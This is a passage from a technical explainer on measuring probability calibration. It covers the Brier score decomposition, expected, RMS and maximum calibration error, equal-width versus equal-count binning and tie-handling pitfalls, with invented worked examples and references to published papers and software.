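A small example shows why the within-bin variance and covariance terms matter. A forecaster gives one event a probability of 0 and another a probability of 1, and both forecasts prove right, so the Brier score is 0. If both forecasts go into a single bin from 0 to 1, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 0.5, so reliability is 0. Resolution is also 0 because there is only one bin, and uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The usual three-part formula, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, therefore gives 0.25 instead of 0. Adding the within-bin variance of 0.25 and subtracting the within-bin covariance term of 0.5 brings the total back to 0.

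For a calibrated forecaster, the covariance term is on average twice the variance term, as in this example, so the usual three parts overstate the score by the within-bin variance. That excess is about 0.003 if the forecasts are spread evenly over bins 0.2 wide, and under 0.001 if the bins are 0.1 wide.

Stephenson and colleagues also tested the formula on forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. They combined seven climate models and pooled 4,928 cases from 88 forecast dates and 56 locations. The Brier score without binning was 0.19. With a single bin, reliability and resolution were both zero, which left only the uncertainty of 0.25. The within-bin terms were substantial with five bins or fewer. As the bins became narrower, the score calculated from reliability, resolution and uncertainty alone came closer to the true score. They warned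 that the within-bin terms could stay large with more bins if the forecasts were fewer or less skilful.

They added the two terms to the resolution, which made it much less sensitive to bin width. They chose resolution over reliability because a forecaster cannot easily remove the within-bin terms by recalibrating. According to the manual page *Compute Brier Score And Its Decomposition And Brier Skill Score*, the R package s2dverification calculates both terms along with the usual three.

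A midpoint is a legitimate reference when forecasters publish only the bin, as weather services sometimes do. Stephenson and colleagues mention a seasonal forecasting system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that issued temperature probabilities in seven unequal categories, the highest of which ran from 0.7 to 1. If a user sees only that category and reads it as 85%, the bin-midpoint error correctly measures how far off that reading is. Checking whether the underlying system is calibrated still requires the bin's average confidence.

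### Who uses midpoints and who uses averages

According to Silva Filho and colleagues, early reliability diagrams had markers at the bin midpoints, and later work moved them to the average score. Their early examples are the plots by Sanders, by Murphy and Winkler, and by Lichtenstein and colleagues in 1977 and 1982. *Cumulative differences between paired samples* (2023) defines the diagram with averages on both axes. If some observations count for more than others, as they might in a survey, both averages use the same weights. Lane also advises placing markers at the mean confidence. But midpoints are still in use, and Dimitriadis and colleagues say researchers plot against either the midpoint or the average.

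Software differs in the same way. In Python, scikit-learn's `calibration_curve` function returns the mean predicted probability in each bin, according to its documentation page, *sklearn.calibration.calibration_curve*. `SpecsVerification`, the R package that draws consistency bars, also returns averages. The R package `verification` uses midpoints. Its `brier` function sorts forecasts into ten bins by default and treats each bin's midpoint as the forecast, according to the package's CRAN manual. Pocernich (2019) documents the helper function that makes this substitution.

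Under that default, the calibrated model that always predicts 0.97 gets a reliability of 0.02 squared, or 0.0004, when the correct value is 0. The error is small in squared units, but it comes from using the bin midpoint, not from the model. Setting the option "bins" to false avoids it by making the function treat each distinct forecast value separately.

Published plots vary in whether they use the bin midpoint or the average confidence. The *Probability Verification* page of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, sorts forecasts into 10% intervals and gives their midpoints as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The machine-learning paper *Socrates Loss* (2026) follows Guo and colleagues in using fixed-width bins and the average confidence in each.

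A bar chart can lead readers to compare accuracy with the bin midpoint even when the author has calculated average confidence. The bar for bin E spans 0.8 to 1 and reaches 0.92, slightly above the diagonal's height of 0.9 at the middle of the bar, so the model looks underconfident. A mark at the average confidence of 0.96 prevents that reading.

Readers can often tell whether a diagram plots bins at their midpoints or at their average confidence. Evenly spaced points along the horizontal axis suggest midpoints, since averages usually fall at irregular positions. If the paper also gives the bin counts and the model's overall average confidence, readers can average the horizontal positions, weighted by bin count. The result should equal the overall average if the points are plotted at average confidence. In the invented data, midpoints give 0.848, while the true overall average is 0.902.

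Even without the averages, a reader can work out limits for each bin's calibration gap, because the average confidence must lie within the bin. The gap is at least the accuracy minus the bin's upper boundary and at most the accuracy minus its lower boundary. The limits are +0.20 to +0.40 for bin A and +0.10 to +0.30 for bin B, so both observed gaps must be positive. Bins D and E hold most of the answers, but their limits are −0.10 to +0.10 and −0.08 to +0.12, so a reader cannot tell from a midpoint plot whether their gaps are positive or negative.

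## Weighting by population: expected, RMS and maximum calibration error

The calibration gaps of the five bins in the invented data set are +0.30, +0.20, +0.10, −0.04 and −0.04. Comparing the model with another usually requires a single number. The unweighted average of the gaps' absolute values is 0.136, but weighting each bin by its number of answers gives 0.044. Only the weighted average estimates how far the model's confidence is from its true accuracy on a typical answer.

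### The average distance from true accuracy

Suppose someone could collect an unlimited number of answers from a model and so learn its true accuracy at every exact level of confidence. Call this accuracy $a(p)$ for confidence $p$. An answer with confidence $p$ is then off by the distance $|a(p) - p|$. The ideal calibration error is the average of this distance over all the model's answers,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|a(C) - C|\,\big],$$

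where $C$ is the confidence of an answer drawn at random.

Suppose a model uses only two levels of confidence. It gives 90% of its answers a confidence of 0.95 and gets 90% of those right, and it gives the other 10% a confidence of 0.60 and gets 70% of those right. The average distance between confidence and accuracy over all answers is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.055. Averaging over the two levels instead would give 0.075, even if the model used the lower level only once in a million answers.

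Guo and colleagues start from this average, but they suggest a worst-case version for high-risk uses, the largest distance at any level of confidence:

$$\max_p |a(p) - p|.$$

Another version squares the distances before averaging and takes the square root at the end, which gives large distances more influence:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(a(C) - C)^2\big]}.$$

For the two-level model, the largest distance is 0.10 and the root-mean-square (RMS) distance is 0.057. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, place the average, RMS and maximum distances in one family. Each measure in the family raises the distances to a power of at least 1, averages the results, and takes the corresponding root. A power of 1 gives the plain average, a power of 2 gives the RMS distance, and the result approaches the maximum as the power grows without limit.

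### From the ideal to the binned formulas

A binned estimate of these quantities uses the accuracy of each bin, $\text{acc}_k$, in place of $a(p)$ and its average confidence, $\text{conf}_k$, in place of $p$. The calibration gap of bin $k$ is $g_k = \text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k$.

The weights follow from the word "average" in the ideal quantity. If someone draws one of the $n$ answers at random, it comes from bin $k$ with probability $n_k/n$. An average over answers is therefore the sum of the bins' averages, each multiplied by that probability. The expected calibration error (ECE), the RMS calibration error and the maximum calibration error (MCE) are

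$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,|g_k|, \qquad \text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,g_k^2}, \qquad \text{MCE} = \max_k |g_k|.$$

The MCE has no weights because it looks only for the largest gap.

| Bin | Share of answers | Size of gap | Share × gap | Share × squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.0015 | 0.000450 |
| B | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.0020 | 0.000400 |
| C | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.000250 |
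| D | 0.160 | 0.04 | 0.0064 | 0.000256 |
| E | 0.800 | 0.04 | 0.0320 | 0.001280 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.0444 | 0.002636 |

The ECE is 0.044. The RMS calibration error is the square root of 0.002636, or 0.051. The MCE is 0.30, the gap in bin A.

If the bins count equally, the average absolute gap is 0.136 and the RMS gap is 0.169, each about three times its weighted value. Bins A, B and C hold 4% of the answers but contribute 88% of the average absolute gap. Equal weighting can also reverse the direction of the error. The unweighted mean of the five signed gaps is +0.104, which suggests that the model is underconfident by about 10 percentage points, but over the 1,000 answers it is overconfident by about 3 points.

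Weighting bins equally also makes the result depend heavily on single answers in small bins. If the model had got one of its two right answers in bin A wrong, the bin's accuracy would drop from 0.40 to 0.20 and its gap from 0.30 to 0.10. The ECE would barely change, from 0.044 to 0.043, but the equally weighted average would fall from 0.136 to 0.096. With population weights, one answer can never move the ECE by more than $1/n$, here 0.001. With equal weights, an answer in bin A can move the average by 0.04, which is 160 times the 0.00025 possible in bin E, only because bin A holds far fewer answers.

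Weighting bins by population gives the same result as weighting them equally when every bin holds the same number of predictions, so the choice of bins determines whether the weights matter. *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models* (Nguyen and O'Connor, 2015) sorts predictions into bins of equal population but keeps the weights in the formula, since the last bin may end up larger than the others.

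### The order of the measures

For the same answers in the same bins, the measures always come in the same order:

$$|\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}| \;\le\; \text{ECE} \;\le\; \text{RMS} \;\le\; \text{MCE}.$$

In the invented data, the four values are 0.032, 0.044, 0.051 and 0.30.

The difference between overall accuracy and average confidence is the weighted sum of the signed gaps. Positive and negative gaps cancel in that sum but not in the ECE, so the ECE is at least as large as the absolute difference. Bins A, B and C together contribute +0.006 and bins D and E contribute −0.038, so the difference is −0.032 and the ECE is 0.044. The ECE would equal the absolute difference if every bin's gap had the same sign.

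The ECE can't exceed the RMS calibration error because a variance can't be negative. The variance of the gap sizes across all the answers is

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\big(|g_k| - \text{ECE}\big)^2 = \text{RMS}^2 - \text{ECE}^2 \ge 0.$$

Equality holds only if every bin has a gap of the same size. Here the variance is 0.002636 − 0.0444², or about 0.00066, so the gap sizes have a standard deviation of 0.026 around their average of 0.044.

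As for the last step, no squared gap is larger than MCE², so their weighted average can't be larger either.

The lower bound on the ECE is useful when a paper has no reliability diagram. If the paper reports an average confidence of 0.902 and an accuracy of 0.870, the ECE and the RMS calibration error on those answers are both at least 0.032 for any choice of bins. A small difference between average confidence and accuracy doesn't show that either error is small, because large gaps in opposite directions can cancel.

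RMS calibration error can't be lower than ECE when both are computed from the same answers and bins, so comparing the two is also a check for mistakes. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of three language models on multiple-choice questions in dozens of languages. In its main table, the RMS figure is lower than the ECE in 20 of 30 pairs. The widest gap is between an ECE of 0.317 and an RMS figure of 0.071.

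Their formulas use equal-width bins for the ECE and unequal-width bins for the RMS calibration error. This could explain an RMS error below the ECE if opposite gaps cancel in one set of bins but not in the other. It could not explain so large a difference in a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, because the ECE of such a model equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, and the RMS error can't be below that value in any set of bins. Huang and colleagues describe the tuned models as increasingly overconfident in all languages, so their ECE and RMS columns probably differ in some other way as well.

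### What squaring changes

A gap of 0.30 is 7.5 times as large as a gap of 0.04, but after squaring it counts 56 times as much. The three small bins of the invented data account for 14% of the ECE but 42% of the sum under the square root. If their 40 answers had been perfectly calibrated, the ECE would have dropped from 0.044 to 0.038, and the RMS calibration error from 0.051 to 0.039.

Squaring can therefore change which of two models looks worse. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) tested image classifiers on a mixture of half ordinary test images and half images that belonged to none of the classifier's categories. They counted every answer on the second half as wrong, so a calibrated classifier should give those answers low confidence. Without the paper's proposed method, a classifier for photographed house numbers had an average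 error (the ECE formula) of 10.9%, and a classifier for ten kinds of animals and vehicles had 12.6%. Their RMS calibration errors were in the opposite order, at 22.3% for the house numbers and 19.4% for the animals and vehicles. The RMS error for the house numbers was about twice the average error, so the size of the error must have varied widely between bins.

Whether to square the gaps depends on how much harm large ones do. If a gap of 0.20 does exactly twice the harm of a gap of 0.10, the ECE adds up the harm correctly. If large gaps do disproportionate harm, the RMS version is closer. But when bins are unevenly filled, the largest gaps tend to occur in the smallest bins, where chance has the most effect, and squaring gives those bins more relative influence. Chance keeps both measures above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model.

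Hendrycks and colleagues give another reason to prefer squares. They call the absolute version an "improper scoring rule". A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by announcing what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain has a 70% chance, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for a dry day). Announcing 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while announcing 100% gives 0.30. With a squared penalty, announcing 70% gives the lowest expected penalty, 0.21.

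This is a good argument against scoring single forecasts by absolute differences, but a weaker one against the ECE, which averages the outcomes in a bin before comparing them with the confidence. Forecasters who announce the true probabilities have an ideal calibration error of zero, whether or not the differences are squared.

### The reliability term of the Brier score

The RMS calibration error is also older, because its square is the reliability term of the Brier score. Meteorologists had been splitting that score into parts since the 1960s, and Murphy gave the usual three-part split in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973).

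The split takes two steps. Assume that every answer in bin $k$ has the same confidence, $\text{conf}_k$. The outcomes in the bin are ones and zeros with an average of $\text{acc}_k$ and a variance of $\text{acc}_k(1-\text{acc}_k)$. The average squared distance of a set of numbers from any fixed point is their variance plus the squared distance from their average to that point, so the average squared error in the bin is

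$$\text{acc}_k(1-\text{acc}_k) + (\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k)^2.$$

Taking the weighted average over all the bins gives

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,g_k^2}_{\text{reliability}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\text{acc}_k(1-\text{acc}_k)}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

The reliability term is the square of the RMS calibration error. Refinement is low when each bin's accuracy is close to 0 or 1, which means the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

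The second step splits refinement. The variance of all the outcomes is $\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$, where $\text{acc}$ is the overall accuracy. This total equals the average variance within the bins plus the variance between them, so

$$\text{refinement} = \underbrace{\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\text{acc}_k - \text{acc})^2}_{\text{resolution}}.$$

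For the invented data, reliability is 0.0026, uncertainty is 0.87 × 0.13 = 0.1131, and resolution is 0.0109, so the Brier score is 0.0026 + 0.1131 − 0.0109 = 0.1048. About 2.5% of it comes from miscalibration. Most of the rest arises because the model gets 13% of the questions wrong and its confidence only partly separates those from the ones it gets right. If the confidences vary within a bin, the decomposition also needs the two extra terms that Stephenson and colleagues derived.

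Zhu and Ebert, who worked on forecast verification, describe the reliability term as the weighted error of the reliability curve. So meteorologists were already weighting each point by its number of forecasts long before machine-learning researchers took up the subject.

In *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht defined ECE and MCE for yes/no classifiers, using ten bins, to summarize how far a reliability diagram departs from the diagonal. Guo and colleagues applied both to a classifier's top answer and made ECE their main measure, and many later papers followed them.

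Nguyen and O'Connor, also in 2015, instead took the square root of the Brier score's reliability term. They considered the logarithmic score, which splits in a similar way, but it can become infinite for probabilities near 0, and they feared that errors in the estimates would cause trouble there. In one of their tests, two simple classifiers predicted whether a tweet's author had included a smiley. Their F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) were nearly the same, at 73.8% and 72.9%, but their RMS calibration errors were 0.105 and 0.041. The Hendrycks and Kumar papers also use the squared form.

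### The same names for different measures

Kumar and colleagues call the RMS version just "calibration error", as do Nguyen and O'Connor, though other authors would probably take that phrase to mean ECE. Hendrycks and colleagues call the ECE formula "MAD calibration error". Silva Filho and colleagues expand ECE as "estimated calibration error", because the number comes from a sample.

"MCE" is even easier to misread. Kumar and colleagues use it for marginal calibration error, which combines the squared errors of every category's probability and involves no maximum. "RMSE" can also mislead. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues list it as a calibration measure beside ECE and MCE, but it is not the RMS calibration error. In one of their simulations, the recalibrated predictions had an RMSE of 0.38 and a maximum calibration error of 0.09, which the RMS calibration error can't exceed. The RMSE figure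 is consistent with the root-mean-square difference between single predictions and their outcomes, which is the square root of the Brier score.

The Brier score also has two versions. Brier's original sums the squared errors over every category, so for a yes/no event it counts both the "yes" and the "no" and is exactly twice the version above. The square root of its reliability term is 0.073 for the invented data, instead of 0.051.

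ECE and MCE also depend on which predicted probabilities go into the formula. Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example of 30 cases in three categories, with five bins. The ECE is 0.212 for the top answers, 0.187 for the probabilities of the first category alone, and 0.179 when averaged over all three categories. The MCE is 0.30 for the top answers and 0.48 for the first category.

According to its *Calibration Error* documentation, the Python library TorchMetrics computes all three measures with a single function. The setting "norm" selects ECE ("l1", the default), RMS ("l2") or MCE ("max"), with 15 bins of equal width unless the user changes the number. In a test case from the documentation that is easy to check by hand, five yes/no forecasts of 0.25, 0.25, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.75 go into two bins, and the event happens only in the last three cases. The gaps are −0.25 in the first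 bin and +0.317 in the second. The function returns 0.2900 for ECE, 0.2918 for RMS and 0.3167 for MCE. Running an example like this is a quick way to find out which formula a piece of software uses. In a paper, the formula, the number and type of bins, and the predictions that went into them are more informative than the name of the measure.

### Rare cases with high stakes

Weighting by population gives a small group of predictions little influence, even if mistakes in that group do serious harm. Suppose a screening tool estimates the risk of a dangerous disease for 1,000 patients and is perfectly calibrated for 990 of them. It estimates a 30% risk for the other ten, but eight of them have the disease. If those ten have their own bin, the ECE is 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005, which most people would consider excellent. But a doctor who sends home everyone with an estimated risk of 30% or less would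 send home all ten, including the eight who are sick.

Squaring the gaps helps a little, but the screening tool's RMS calibration error is still only 0.05, the same as that of a tool that is off by 5 percentage points for every patient. The screening tool's MCE is 0.50, which does reveal the problem.

The MCE has the opposite weakness, since it can depend entirely on a bin with hardly any data. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that it can even depend on a single prediction. If a bin holds one answer with a confidence of 0.6, its gap is 0.4 if the answer is right and 0.6 if it is wrong, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. In the invented data, the MCE of 0.30 comes from bin A, whose gap could well be due to chance. The MCE also doesn't depend on how common large gaps are. A model that was off by 0.29 in every bin would have a lower MCE than this one, though it would be much worse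 calibrated.

Reporting the sensitive region separately, with its own count and interval, is often better. In the invented data, the 40 answers with confidence below 0.6 have an average confidence of 0.40 and an accuracy of 0.55 (95% Wilson interval 0.40 to 0.69). Someone who plans to discard low-confidence answers learns more from those figures than from an ECE of 0.044 or an MCE of 0.30. More than half of the discarded answers would have been right, though the evidence that the model is underconfident there is weak. The evaluator should choose the region before seeing the results, because the worst-looking part of any plot looks bad partly by chance.

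If the costs are known, they can go into the weights. Let $c_k$ be the cost of a given error for an answer in bin $k$, relative to the other bins. A cost-weighted version of the ECE is

$$\frac{\sum_k n_k c_k |g_k|}{\sum_k n_k c_k}.$$

Suppose errors matter 20 times as much for the 40 answers in bins A, B and C as for the rest. Weighting them accordingly gives a calibration error of 0.090, about double the ordinary ECE. But those 40 answers now carry 45% of the weight, so the estimate is also much noisier, and it would be sensible to collect more answers of that kind before relying on it. The marginal calibration error of Kumar and colleagues similarly weights each category by its importance. They give the example of a diagnosis system that assigns 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions, whose users would also want the 10% to be accurate.

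Counting all bins equally is also a choice about how much each error matters. In the invented data, it amounts to treating an error on an answer in bin A as 160 times as serious as the same error in bin E. That may be right for some uses, but the evaluator should then be able to say why.

### A forecaster who always states the overall accuracy

Suppose a second model answers the same 1,000 questions, also gets 870 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.87. All its answers fall in one bin, with a gap of zero. Its ECE, RMS calibration error and MCE are all 0, compared with 0.044, 0.051 and 0.30 for the original model. But because every answer has the same confidence, the confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check.

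If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning has zero expected, RMS and maximum calibration error, even though the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Weighting the bins differently doesn't help, because the only filled bin has no gap.

Resolution does distinguish the two models. It is 0.0109 for the original model and 0 for the constant one, because the constant model has only one bin and that bin's accuracy is the overall accuracy. The Brier score combines resolution with calibration:

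| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0026 | 0.0109 | 0.1131 | 0.1048 |
| Always 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0.1131 | 0.1131 |

The original model has the better (lower) Brier score because it gains about four times as much from separating its right and wrong answers as it loses through miscalibration. For this reason, Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting calibration errors together with proper scoring rules such as the Brier score. The Brier score alone is not enough, since a poor score can come from bad calibration, low resolution or hard questions, and only the separate terms show which. When two models answer the same questions with different accuracy, their uncertainty terms also differ, so a better Brier score may just reflect more right answers.

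Hendrycks and colleagues offer a different remedy for classifiers that make few mistakes and give their mistakes the same high confidence as everything else. They add the Soft F1 score, which measures how well low confidence picks out the mistakes. If $d_i$ is 1 minus the confidence of answer $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\frac{2\sum_i d_i m_i}{\sum_i d_i + \sum_i m_i}.$$

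The Soft F1 score equals 1 if the model gives every mistake a confidence of 0 and every right answer a confidence of 1. The model that always states 0.87 scores 0.13, and the original model scores 0.23 if each answer has its bin's average confidence. So the score penalizes the constant model, but it can also reward bad calibration. If the original model gave all 40 answers in bins A, B and C a confidence of 0, its score would rise to 0.27, although it got 22 of those answers right. Resolution is therefore safer to report alongside a calibration error.

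Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always improve the reliability part of the Brier score after the fact, but can't improve the resolution part. Replacing each of the original model's confidences with its bin's observed accuracy would reduce the reliability term to 0 and the Brier score to 0.102 on these 1,000 answers. The gain would be smaller on new answers, because the accuracies of bins A, B and C are estimated from so little data. Such corrections can't help the constant model, because its single confidence already equals its accuracy.

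## Equal-width bins and equally filled bins

The ECE, the RMS calibration error and the MCE are all computed from the calibration gaps of the bins, so all three can change when an evaluator moves the bin boundaries. Equal-width bins each cover the same range of confidence and can hold different numbers of answers. Equal-count bins, also called equal-mass, quantile or adaptive bins, can vary in width so that each holds the same number of answers.

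### How each method sorts the answers

For equal-width bins, the evaluator first chooses a number of bins, $M$. If boundary values go into the lower bin, as in Guo and colleagues' convention, an answer with confidence $p$ belongs in bin number

$$\lceil pM \rceil,$$

which is $pM$ rounded up to a whole number. (A confidence of exactly 0 goes into bin 1.) With five bins, a confidence of 0.74 gives 3.7, so the answer goes into the fourth bin, D. The boundaries don't depend on the data, so a reader can compare two models bin by bin. Many authors use ten bins or fewer, a habit that Xenopoulos and colleagues trace back to Hallenbeck's rain table of 1920.

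Equal-count bins take their boundaries from the data. Nguyen and O'Connor set out the procedure in 2015:

1. Choose a target bin size $\beta$, such as 100.
2. Sort the answers by confidence, from lowest to highest.
3. Put the first $\beta$ answers in bin 1, the next $\beta$ in bin 2, and so on.
4. If the last bin has fewer than $\beta$ answers, merge it with the one before. With 1,030 answers and $\beta = 100$, the tenth bin ends up with 130.
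5. Calculate each bin's average confidence and accuracy, and from them the population-weighted RMS calibration error.

Nguyen and O'Connor worked on language-processing tasks such as labelling the part of speech of each word, where most probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Equal-width bins in the middle of the scale then hold few predictions, so their accuracies are noisy. The accuracy of a bin with $\beta$ answers has a standard error of at most $0.5/\sqrt{\beta}$, wherever the bin lies on the scale. This limit is 0.05 for 100 answers and 0.007 for the 5,000 they used in their experiments.

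Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, turned the idea into a measure for classifiers, the adaptive calibration error (ACE). They fix the number of bins, $R$, instead of their size, and sort the probabilities of each of the $K$ categories separately:

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big|\text{acc}(r,k) - \text{conf}(r,k)\big|.$$

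The formula needs no weights because every bin holds the same number of predictions. Nixon and colleagues argued that modern networks are so confident that one or two of the usual 10 to 20 equal-width bins determine most of the ECE. They wanted narrow bins where most predictions fall and wide ones elsewhere. If a model gives only one confidence per answer, as language models usually do, ACE is the ECE with equal-count bins. The code for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark covered later, also uses equal-count bins.

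### The example, value by value

The invented model gave only eight different confidences.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 2 | 0.400 | +0.300 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 5 | 0.500 | +0.200 |
| 0.50 | 25 | 15 | 0.600 | +0.100 |
| 0.70 | 32 | 22 | 0.688 | −0.013 |
| 0.75 | 128 | 90 | 0.703 | −0.047 |
| 0.90 | 160 | 146 | 0.913 | +0.013 |
| 0.95 | 320 | 294 | 0.919 | −0.031 |
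| 1.00 | 320 | 296 | 0.925 | −0.075 |

Bin D combined the answers at 0.70 and 0.75, and bin E combined those at 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. Using one group per stated value instead of the five bins raises the ECE from 0.044 to 0.048 and the RMS calibration error from 0.051 to 0.059.

The whole increase in the ECE comes from the answers at 0.90. The model got two more of them right than a calibrated model would on average, and 34 fewer right at 0.95 and 1.00. In bin E these differences partly cancel, leaving a shortfall of 32, but in separate groups their sizes add up to 36. The extra four answers in 1,000 raise the ECE by 0.004. The RMS error grows for this reason and also because bin E's gap of −0.04 is an average of three unequal gaps, and squaring gives the largest of them more influence.

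Splitting a bin never lowers either measure on the same answers, because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. More bins therefore tend to give higher scores.

The finer groups reveal some real miscalibration. A calibrated model is never wrong when it states a confidence of 1.00, but this model was wrong on 24 of the 320 answers it gave at that confidence. The five-bin plot merged those answers with others and showed a gap of −0.04. But the gap at 0.90 is about half a standard error, so the extra 0.004 in the ECE may well be due to chance.

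When a confidence falls on a bin boundary, the ECE can depend on which bin it goes into. With ten equal-width bins, the ECE is 0.048 if a confidence of 0.90 goes into the lower bin. If it goes into the upper bin with 0.95 and 1.00, the ECE is 0.044, the same as with five bins.

### What ten bins of 100 show

Sorting the same answers into ten equal-count bins requires splitting groups of tied answers. Only 72 answers have a confidence below 0.75, so the first bin needs 28 of the 128 answers at 0.75 to reach 100. The fairest split is proportional, so the first bin gets 28/128 of the correct answers in that group, or about 19.7. The other groups are split the same way.

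| Bins | ECE | RMS calibration error | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bin for everything | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Five equal-width bins | 0.044 | 0.051 | 0.300 |
| One group per stated value | 0.048 | 0.059 | 0.300 |
| Ten bins of 100 answers | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.075 |

The ECE and the RMS error hardly differ from their five-bin values, but the plot looks very different. The three points that stood far above the diagonal have disappeared. The first bin covers every confidence from 0.10 to 0.75. Its average confidence is 0.594 and its accuracy is 0.637, a gap of +0.04, which is about one standard error.

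Five answers no longer determine the MCE, which is an improvement, but the new plot also loses the information about low confidence. The model got 22 of its 40 least confident answers right, against 16 for a calibrated model, and the plot gives no sign of this. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge the problem and write that where predictions are very sparse, it may be better to accept a noisier estimate from predictions that are closer together.

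At the other end of the scale, the last three bins contain only answers at 1.00, so their points coincide at (1.00, 0.925). The points for the fifth and sixth bins also coincide, so only seven points are visible for the ten bins.

Xenopoulos and colleagues show the same effect on a real classifier. Both of their diagrams are calculated correctly, but the classifier looks well calibrated with equal-count bins and clearly miscalibrated between 0.5 and 0.9 with equal-width bins.

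### Cancellation within a bin

Wide bins can hide much larger errors than those in the invented data. Nixon and colleagues construct a model that gives 450 answers a confidence of 0.52, all wrong, and 550 answers a confidence of 0.58, all right. In a single bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. With the two groups in separate bins, the ECE is 0.465. Twenty equal-width bins would separate them, because 0.55 would be a boundary. Ten equal-count bins would also reveal the problem, with an ECE of 0.423.

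No choice of confidence bins can separate opposite errors that occur at the same confidence. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* describes a model that chooses among options supplied by the user. It was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with 11 or more options and underconfident by 0.05 on questions with three to five. Its ECE over all 1,065 questions was 0.073. Computing the ECE for each of the four question types and weighting the results by the number of questions gives 0.107, although part of that increase is probably chance error in the smaller groups. The paper's own average over types is 0.143, but it counts each type equally, including one with 25 questions.

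Choosing the number of bins is therefore a compromise between noise and cancellation. Nguyen and O'Connor called choosing a fair bin size "a major unsolved issue". They noted that calibration looks better than it is if bins are too large, and worse if they are too small.

Later authors have proposed rules that depend on the number of answers:

- *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses equal-count bins for four-option questions, since few answers have a confidence near the minimum of 0.25. It takes the number of bins from Sturges' rule, $\lceil \log_2 n + 1 \rceil$, which gives 11 for 1,000 answers.
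- *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* cites a proposal by Futami and Fujisawa that the number should grow as the cube root of $n$, so that eight times as many answers call for twice as many bins.
- The authors of a 2020 preprint on bias in calibration measures proposed the ECE-sweep. According to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), it uses as many equal-count bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

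Another approach lets isotonic regression choose the boundaries, as a later section explains.

### How software splits tied answers

Many language-model answers have exactly the same confidence, so sorting by confidence doesn't determine their order. If the software keeps tied answers in the order of the input file, that order affects the result. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, traced an error in his earlier results to this cause.

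Suppose a file lists all the wrong answers before all the right ones, and the model gives every answer the same confidence $p$, which equals its accuracy. Many small equal-count bins will then contain only wrong answers, with a gap of size $p$, and the rest only right answers, with a gap of $1-p$. The wrong answers make up a share $1-p$ of the total, so the ECE is roughly

$$(1-p)\,p + p\,(1-p) = 2p(1-p),$$

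although the model is perfectly calibrated. For the model that always states 0.87, the formula gives 0.226. With ten bins of 100 the figure is 0.208, because one bin contains both kinds of answer. The correct ECE is 0.

Putting the wrong answers first within each group of ties would also raise the original invented model's ECE with ten bins of 100 from 0.043 to 0.082.

Biswas tested detectors that classify videos and images as real or fake, using data sorted by label. His earlier analysis had suggested that weak detectors stay badly calibrated even after a correction fitted to the right labels. The correction makes a weak detector assign nearly the same probability to every item, which produces many ties, so the sorting error was largest for those detectors. When the ECE was calculated properly, any suitable correction lowered it to between 0.008 and 0.06 on all 61 sets he tested. Differences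 in calibration between demographic groups, which had looked significant, also disappeared.

Shuffling the answers before sorting removes the systematic error, but the result then varies slightly from one shuffle to the next. Splitting tied answers between bins in proportion, as above, avoids that variation. Keeping each group of ties in one bin also works, but the bins then no longer hold equal numbers of answers.

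### Stated confidences in six language models

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, studied how language models use a confidence scale. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two LLaMA-4 models and two Qwen3 models on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects; 1,319 school-level mathematics problems from GSM8K; and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. They asked each model for an answer and then for a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). Other prompts used different scales, and they converted all the numbers to a range from 0 to 1.

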